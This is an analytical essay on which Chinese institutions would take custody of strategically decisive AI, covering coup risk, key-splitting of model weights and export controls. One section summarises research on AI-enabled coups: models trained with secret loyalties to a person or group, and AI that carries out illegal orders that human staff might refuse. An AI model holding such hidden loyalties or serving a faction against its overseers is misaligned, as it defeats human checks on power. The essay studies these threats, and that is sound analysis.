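A ruler choosing a custodian for powerful AI must also consider his own safety. Political scientists have studied this problem in ordinary armies. The leader of a one-party state wants officers who are good enough to beat a foreign enemy and loyal enough not to overthrow him, and these are not always the same people. *How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly 2022) examined more than 10,000 PLA appointments and found that ties to the leader were a key factor in promotion, though leaders generally tried to balance loyalty with professional skill. They favoured loyal officers when they felt threatened at home and experienced ones when the threat came from abroad.

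The American think tank RAND (2025) describes other ways to prevent coups, such as splitting up the chain of command. These measures make an army safer for its ruler but worse at fighting.

Giving AI to the military would appeal strongly to Xi because soldiers are used to keeping secrets and the chain of command from him to the operators could be very short. A project under the CMC would need no shareholders, ministry meetings or regulatory filings. But the army already has the troops and weapons to remove him. If a group of officers also had a decisive AI system, they might be able to use it to plan a coup, read the communications of Xi's loyalists and paralyse the other security forces.

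Chinese leaders seem to worry more about a politician with friends in the army than about a general acting alone. In *Networks of coercion*, Jost and Mattingly (2025) used the careers of 34,140 officers to map ties between China's civilian and military elites from 1927 to 2014. Civilians with strong military ties were more likely to join the Central Committee but less likely to reach the Politburo Standing Committee, especially if they were outside the leader's own circle. We would expect this pattern if leaders welcomed such people as allies but feared them as equals. If the army controlled the most powerful AI, military ties would become more valuable to politicians.

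A coup is probably harder to organise now than it was under Hu. Mattingly's *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, a Wilson Center study of over 12,000 appointments, found that career ties to a general on the CMC strongly predicted promotion under Hu but mattered much less under Xi. Plotters have to trust each other, and after three years of purges few officers can be sure who is reporting on whom. That lowers the risk of military custody today, though the officers who survive may have more reason to fear Xi.

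Under civilian custody, the staff of a ministry or company would struggle to turn an AI system into physical control of Beijing, because they command no troops. But many more people would know about the system than under military custody, including engineers, executives, regulators and several members of the Standing Committee. Any of them might object or leak, and a foreign intelligence service would have more people to recruit.

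Xi would not necessarily trust the civilian security services either. Early in his rule he purged the Party apparatus that oversees the police and courts. The political scientist Minxin Pei, quoted by Perry, thinks this may have been the most thorough purge of the coercive apparatus since the Cultural Revolution. A surveillance model under the police would worry a ruler for much the same reason as a war-planning model under the army.

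### Could he divide it?

Xi could avoid choosing by making sure that no one body could use the AI alone. China already keeps most nuclear warheads apart from the missiles that would carry them. Pei describes domestic surveillance as a "distributed" system in which several security agencies and other bodies share the work and a Party body coordinates them.

For AI, the simplest division would separate the tasks. A civilian data centre could own the computers, the People's Armed Police could guard the building, and a Party office could approve each use. Encryption would make the division firmer. A standard mathematical method can split an encryption key into three shares, so that any two recover the key and one alone reveals nothing. Suppose the CMC, the State Council and the Central Committee's General Office each held a share of the key to the model weights. If the CMC refused to cooperate,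 the other two could still start the model, and the CMC couldn't start it alone.

Xi would have to decide which failure he feared more. If any two of the three shares of the key are enough to start the system, two bodies can conspire against the third, and against him. If all three are required, any one body can block the system, perhaps in the middle of a war. He could hold a share himself and make it compulsory, but then nobody could start the system if he had a stroke.

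The method also controls only who can start a model. While the model runs, its weights are on the computers in usable form, and an operator could try to copy them. Engineers can slow this by limiting the data centre's outgoing connection. At one megabit per second, a two-terabyte model would take about six months to send out, though the connection could still carry many pages of text every second. This limit wouldn't stop a technician from walking out with a storage drive, so it would also matter who searched people at the door.

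Xi could also give each hierarchy its own copy, so that neither has an advantage over the other. He could then compare two sets of test results, which would make it harder for one custodian to mislead him. But a second copy would add another chance of theft, and either body could act alone.

All these arrangements would strengthen Xi in normal times, since he would settle the disputes between the bodies. They would also be slow. A leader who believed the United States was months from a decisive system of its own might decide that getting three signatures would take too long.

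### Fewer people who could refuse

Besides the danger that a custodian turns on the ruler, the ruler may use AI to free himself from everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that seizing or keeping power has always required the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, that cooperation is no longer needed. They identify three risks: systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties that someone has secretly trained into them, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

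Suppose an illegal order needs fifty people to carry it out, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or leaking, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 92%. If AI reduces the number of people to five, the chance falls to about 23%. Real people don't decide independently, because they watch one another, and one refusal won't always stop an order. But it is hard to dispute that refusals and leaks become less likely when fewer people are needed. In 1989, as Saunders and Wuthnow recall, some PLA units refused orders to disperse the protesters in Beijing, whereas armed drones that followed every authorised command would have carried out those orders.

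Davidson and colleagues, who had mainly democracies in mind, treat an AI system's loyalty to one leader as a danger. Their warning fits China awkwardly because the PLA's official doctrine already demands "absolute" loyalty to the Party, which in practice now means loyalty to Xi. An engineer who trained a military model to put the law above the Party's orders would come close to what Party writers condemn as "nationalisation" of the army. Saunders and Wuthnow cite a 2014 essay in the Party's main journal warning that such ideas would make the PLA "lose its soul".

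For a sudden seizure of power, military custody looks more dangerous than civilian custody, because the same closed organization would control both the AI and the weapons. Military custody would also suit a ruler who wanted to use AI against his colleagues. He could give orders through a handful of officers, and the premier might not learn of the system until it was too late to object.

Secret loyalties are different, because someone could train them into a model before either hierarchy controlled it. If a founder or a small group of engineers at a private company trained a model to favour them, and the PLA then took the weights and connected them to its command networks, the army would have given those people access to its weapons. Military guards at the data centre would not prevent this. The army would need to test the model thoroughly, and the same engineers might be the people best able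 to do that.

Neither hierarchy offers an independent check, which is a serious objection to the view that civilian custody would be safer. The Congressional Research Service explains that a Party commission oversees the Supreme People's Court and that the Party approves the candidate lists for the legislature. Hope and colleagues note that the central commissions have no external oversight. If an official at the science ministry refused an order to use AI against Xi's rivals, no court would protect them and no newspaper would publish their story.

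That reply is right about formal checks, but officials who can't overrule a leader can still delay, ask for written instructions or quietly tell a colleague, and a week of this may be enough to defeat a plot that depends on surprise. A civilian project would have more such people, spread across more organisations, so it would probably be somewhat harder to misuse. This advantage depends on the project needing them. If a ministry came to need only ten people to run a model instead of two hundred, they would offer little more resistance than a general's staff.

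## Who would hold decisive AI under different conditions?

Xi could leave a strategically decisive AI system with the company that built it, or give it to an existing civilian body, a new commission set over both hierarchies, or the Central Military Commission (CMC). He could choose differently for each system, and for each of the five powers over one system. An AI that breaks into foreign networks and an AI that designs better AI would have different daily users.

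### Four possible custodians

Leaving the system with its company, under civilian supervision, would disrupt the work least. The engineers would stay, the chips would keep running, and private investors would keep covering most of the costs. But officials would have to trust the company to tell them what the model could do and to keep foreign spies out.

The right custodian among the existing civilian bodies would depend on the AI system. The Cyberspace Administration of China can keep a product off the market, but it has no publicly known power to run a frontier model. The Ministry of State Security already directs hackers and receives reports of software flaws, so it could start using a hacking system quickly. The Central Science and Technology Commission has the widest remit over research, but it borrows its staff from a ministry.

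A new special commission would resemble the one Zhou Enlai led from 1962. It could take chips from one company, engineers from another and test data from the army, which no single ministry can do. But it would have no guards or data centers of its own, so a company or an army unit would hold the model weights for it, while the commission decided who could use the system and for what. The CMC would obey the commission only as long as Xi, who chairs the CMC, wanted it to.

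The leadership could get much the same result by expanding the science and technology commission, which already coordinates military-civil fusion in research. A single internal document might be enough to add two generals and give the commission the power to allocate chips. Outsiders might not hear of the change for months.

The CMC could guard an AI system better than any other body and use it with the fewest people knowing, but it is the least able to improve one.

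### Would Beijing nationalise its laboratories?

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that Beijing is more likely to steer its laboratories than to seize them. Chinese officials already have leverage through permits, data rules, state purchasing and influence over chips, so they would gain little from formal ownership. Nationalising a laboratory would also slow its decisions and might drive engineers away, and the laboratory could fall behind even with priority access to the state's computers.

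The article gives five conditions under which Beijing would consider harsher measures:

- A laboratory becomes indispensable and resists state guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- China faces a war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten its access to computing.
- The United States or its allies cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
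- Beijing loses control of computing, perhaps because laboratories rely on data centres abroad.

The last condition is already partly true, because Chinese companies rent many chips abroad. Officials seem to tolerate this while chips are scarce. Even if all five conditions held, The Cairo Review predicts that tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions would come before any expropriation.

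I trust this argument more on ownership than on the army, because a state that influences a company can direct its model to either the civilian Party-state or the Central Military Commission. The article also finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved with the military industry, though the House committees' tentative allegations about Zhipu suggest otherwise.

Analysts disagree about how much China's leadership wants artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project within an increasingly centralised Party planning system. The Wire China published the opposite view, that China's aims are mainly economic and that there are no signs of major investment in an AGI Manhattan Project. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* sets out the dispute as a dialogue between a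 Believer and a Skeptic.

The two positions are largely compatible. A government can rank AGI highly in its plans for years without funding a crash programme, and Chinese spending so far fits that pattern. If Jamestown is right about priorities, though, the leadership could start such a programme quickly, because the planning bodies would already be in place.

Some research on general AI also takes place outside the big companies. The city of Beijing and the science ministry backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project testing AI that learns by interacting with its surroundings. The project involves Huawei, a local development zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and CSET thinks it could matter far more than DeepSeek's early work. If a state institute built the first decisive system,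 the civilian state would possess it from the start, without having to nationalise anything, and the CMC would have to ask another part of the government for a copy. That looks unlikely while companies build the best models.

The national AI fund's small stake in DeepSeek fits the steering view. In *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2026) argues that the investment is meant to coordinate DeepSeek's products with the rest of China's AI supply chain, and that it would be naive to see it only as support for a national champion. A seat at shareholder meetings would be useful to a planner who wanted DeepSeek's models to run well on Chinese chips, but it would do very little for a general who wanted exclusive use of them.

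### A system that finds weaknesses

Suppose a Chinese company trained a model that could find unknown flaws in most widely used software and write working attacks. Three groups would want it: companies and regulators to repair Chinese software, the Ministry of State Security to spy, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to prepare for war. Because a model can be copied, all three could have it at the same time.

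Chinese officials have already had to consider what a rival could do with powerful AI. By June 2026, the American National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A July Reuters report carried by The Straits Times cited sources who said the Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security firm 360, said China needed its own version. He had a commercial reason to say so, since he sells security software to the government, but the worry about Mythos is plausible.

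According to Xinhua, the draft export list of October 2026 would ban the export of offensive AI that writes and mutates malicious code, but only restrict the export of defensive AI that helps people find security flaws. Neither rule covers who may use such systems inside China. Judging by the history of Chinese hacking, the intelligence ministry would probably give most of the orders in peacetime and the PLA would in war.

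A weakness in cryptography would be harder to share out. A software company can repair one flaw in days, but replacing an encryption method that banks, ministries and armies all use takes years. In the meantime, whoever knew of the weakness could read foreign messages, including old ones they had intercepted and stored. They would also know that Chinese systems using the same method were exposed. Somebody would have to organise the replacement of those systems in both the civilian and military hierarchies without revealing why, and this is the best reason to expect a special commission for this kind of AI.

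### A system that speeds up research

An AI that accelerated research and industry would probably stay with its company the longest. Factories and chip designers would need access to it, and the government's AI Plus programme aims for that kind of wide use. The company's engineers would also be its most valuable users, since they could use it to develop its successor.

Yet this system could matter more than the other two, because it might produce both of them. A laboratory that could design a better model every month could soon design one that was better at hacking. If China's leaders believed this, they would want to decide which companies got access, how many chips the system used and which experiments were too dangerous to run. They might well leave the weights where they were and put a special commission over the company. The CMC would have a weaker claim, at least until the research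 produced something the military could use as a weapon.

### A system that directs operations

The CMC would almost certainly hold a system that planned and directed military operations. Such a system would need secret data on Chinese forces and would run on military networks, and the defence law lets the CMC decide which weapons the forces have. Companies might still supply the general model it was built on.

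They may also have some of the more specialised technology. The draft export list includes a class of AI agent defined by three tests, according to Rong (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, in the magazine South Reviews. The agent must control at least ten units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, beat more than 90% of people on standard game benchmarks, and either plan at least 20 steps ahead or coordinate at least ten agents at once. Rong connects this class with defence technology, but thinks it might also cover the engines behind game-playing AIs from Tencent and NetEase, which beat professionals at games like *StarCraft II*. Winning a video game does not show that an AI could run a war, which is much less orderly. Still, the army would have a reason to buy from these companies as well as from its usual suppliers.

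The likeliest holders in peacetime are these:

| Power | Hacking system | Research and industry system | Military command system | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying and directing | Company | Company, with civilian officials setting priorities | CMC, buying from companies and state arms firms | Companies far outspend state AI funds; the CMC's chairman approves weapons research |
| Possessing weights and computers | Company, Ministry of State Security and PLA, each with a copy | Company | CMC | Big platforms own most of the chips; PLA units have sought DeepSeek for closed networks |
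| Approving uses | Ministry of State Security for spying, CMC for military use | Civilian regulators, or a special commission if leaders think it decisive | CMC | Companies report software flaws to civilian bodies; the defence law gives the CMC charge of the forces |
| Guarding | Each holder guards its own copy | Company, helped by civilian export controls and travel limits | CMC | The 2026 controls on engineers and exports |
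| Giving orders | Ministry of State Security in peace, CMC in war | Company | CMC | The apparent division of labour in Chinese hacking; the PLA's doctrine that commanders decide |

The evidence is strongest for the military command system, where law and practice agree. For the hacking system, the evidence is mostly an analogy with how China handles hackers and software flaws today. The entries for the research system describe current practice, which leaders would have a reason to abandon if they believed a model was decisive.

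### A slow rise or a sudden jump

These judgements assume peace, fairly scarce chips, many open models, privately owned American laboratories and gradual growth in capability. Changing any one of these conditions alone would change who probably holds the system.

Gradual progress favours the companies. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line, and that competitors can and will copy each advance. It puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, far less than the eight months CAISI estimated for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. If rivals can match a model in three months, and moving it to the army would delay its builders by four, the move would lose the lead it was supposed to protect. There would also be no obvious time to order the move. Meanwhile, the army and the ministries would buy or download what they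 needed.

A sudden jump would reverse this calculation. If a model improved its successor so quickly that its lead grew every month, the leadership could tolerate some disruption and would have much more to lose from a theft. It would need a body able to command companies, chip owners and soldiers at the same time, so a special commission would become the body most likely to hold the power to approve. The CMC would probably provide the guards.

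The company would still have the system first. Outsiders can follow gradual progress through public test scores, but only people in the laboratory would see a jump in an unreleased model's abilities. For some days or weeks, the founder might be the only person in China who both knew about the jump and could give the model orders.

### A crisis over Taiwan

War would make it more valuable to use the models China already had and less valuable to train better ones, because a three-month training run would not help in a battle that might last only three weeks. The CMC would therefore gain the most. It would probably replace the Ministry of State Security as the main body directing a hacking system, and the mobilisation rules would give it first claim on domestic data centres. Foreign governments might cut off access to the rented chips at the same time, leaving fewer for everybody.

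The army could then take over a research system's computers without taking control of the system itself. The system's weights would go unused while the same chips ran copies of the hacking and planning systems.

In a long blockade, if the fighting stopped but sanctions lasted for years, China would need better chips, cheaper energy and new models, and the companies would regain some of their bargaining power. A special commission might do better than the CMC at dividing computers between this work and the army's.

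### Scarce or plentiful chips

When chips are scarce, a company and the army can't both run a large system at full scale, so somebody has to choose between them. In peacetime the planning agency, the NDRC, might decide. If the army wanted a large share of the chips, only a body with authority over both the civilian and military hierarchies could decide, which would strengthen the case for a special commission.

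Sources disagree about how scarce the chips are. In the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin calls the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis", because laboratories have reorganised their work around it. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* describes Chinese computing as severely constrained by embargoes and a lack of money, with the American lead still widening. Both could be right, because a laboratory may cope well with the chips it has and still fall further behind one with ten times as many.

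Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD can link up to 8,192 AI processors into one computing system. If each copy of a two-trillion-parameter model needed 32 of them, about the number it would need of Nvidia's H100, a full system could run roughly 250 copies. That would be plenty for a team of military analysts, but too few for a campaign that needed thousands of copies to search foreign networks.

If chips were plentiful, the PLA could run its own copies of AI models without taking anything from anyone else, and it could even try to train its own. It would have more AI than if chips were scarce, but less reason to seize a company's models.

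### Open or withheld weights

By August 2026, anyone could download Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Chen and Gu, 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*). While the best models are open, it matters little who has custody of them. The advantage goes to whoever has the most chips and the best engineers to adapt the models, which in China mostly means the large platforms.

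Beijing could have stopped the release of open-weight models, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in them. Open models spread Chinese technology abroad, help start-ups attract money and staff, and challenge the high prices of American companies. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end the policy, because the state watches Chinese online platforms closely and the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. A cyber threat to China seems to Webster more likely to end it, but Chinese models still trail American ones at hacking.

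That last reason for tolerance will disappear if a Chinese company catches up. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for both openness and AI that is secure and controllable, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). His speech left room for either policy, and Webster reads it as a sign that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

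According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders loosen rules and use technology for growth when they feel technologically weak, and tighten rules when they feel strong. If this pattern held, they would tighten control over decisive AI. The events of 2026 only partly fit the pattern. Officials restricted engineers and proposed export controls before Chinese models had caught up, which suggests that fear of Mythos, and not only confidence, can lead to tighter rules.

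Withholding model weights from public release would help civilian regulators first. The agency that enforced the restriction would learn which models existed and what they could do, perhaps for the first time. The PLA would have to request a copy instead of downloading one. If regulators or the company refused, the PLA would have a much stronger motive to press for its own custody of the weights.

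### If Washington took over its laboratories

The American government has become more involved with the country's AI companies without taking them over. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the company had to switch off both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable. Also in June, an executive order created a voluntary 30-day period for officials to examine new models before release and rejected a licensing system.

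According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already see such episodes as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. If Washington formally took over the American AI laboratories, anyone in Beijing who wanted to do the same would be in a stronger position. If those laboratories then kept improving, the takeover would also weaken the argument that private competition is the fastest way to build AI.

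If the Pentagon ran the American laboratories, the CMC could claim that it needed to match a military opponent, but the army would not automatically benefit. China would still be trying to catch up or stay level, and for that it would need its companies' engineers to work willingly. A special commission would be a more natural response than a military laboratory.

The Cairo Review, however, argues that foreign customers who fear losing access to American models will turn to open Chinese ones. That would give Beijing a commercial reason to leave its companies alone. I'd expect Beijing's fear to outweigh its commercial interests if the American takeover followed a leap in capability, and those interests to be more likely to prevail if it followed a domestic quarrel between the White House and a company.

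### Signs of a shift

By December 2026 several signs of tighter state control had appeared, most of them on the civilian side.

| Sign | Whom it would favour | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel approval for top engineers | Whichever agency keeps the list | In force, and extended to some families |
| Official definition of a frontier model | Civilian regulators | In the draft export list, for exports only |
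| Registration before an open release | Civilian regulators | Reported in October for DeepSeek and MiniMax |
| An end to open releases of the best models | Civilian regulators at first, then perhaps the CMC | Open releases continued in 2026, though some companies kept their best models closed |
| Security vetting for work on frontier models | A special commission or the CMC | Unclear; travel approval is a possible first step |
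| A new commission over both hierarchies | The special commission | None publicly known, which is weak evidence |
| Classified data centres for frontier models | The CMC or a special commission | Unknown |
| Officers on the commissions that steer AI | A special commission or the CMC | Unknown |

China previously limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and staff of state enterprises, the South Korean site iNews24 (2026) noted in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화*. Under the travel rules, officials have begun to classify private AI staff with these groups, and InternetUA, relaying Bloomberg, reported that Beijing plans to lengthen the list. Vetting would go further, because officials would check people's backgrounds and loyalties before they could work on a model. It could also drive away good researchers, some of whom might leave China early in their careers.

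The draft export list sets numerical thresholds for frontier models. According to Rong, it would restrict the core technology of any large model that used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten.

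Because the draft exempts technology that is already public, it would cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, but not the open versions of these models. The rule would therefore restrict companies most if they kept their models private. That is an odd result for a government worried about losing control of AI, and it suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly about technology transfer. But regulators could later use the same thresholds to make companies report powerful models at home.

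The newest sign is a report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster published it on 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Xinhua described the planned licences for open-source exports as almost immediate, so for now the process seems designed to let releases through. Officials could still refuse a release before publication, and if they refused one for an unusually capable model, that might be the first public evidence that Beijing thought it had decisive AI.

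The signs that would point most clearly to the CMC are the easiest to hide. Satellites may detect a military data centre's heavy use of electricity and cooling, but from above it looks much like a commercial one. The alleged visits to Zhipu by people associated with a military cyber unit are the nearest thing to a public sign so far, and they could have been ordinary sales meetings. Outsiders might learn more if a leading company suddenly stopped publishing papers and releasing models but kept buying chips. A company might also go quiet because a training run had failed, so outsiders would need to see where its engineers went next.
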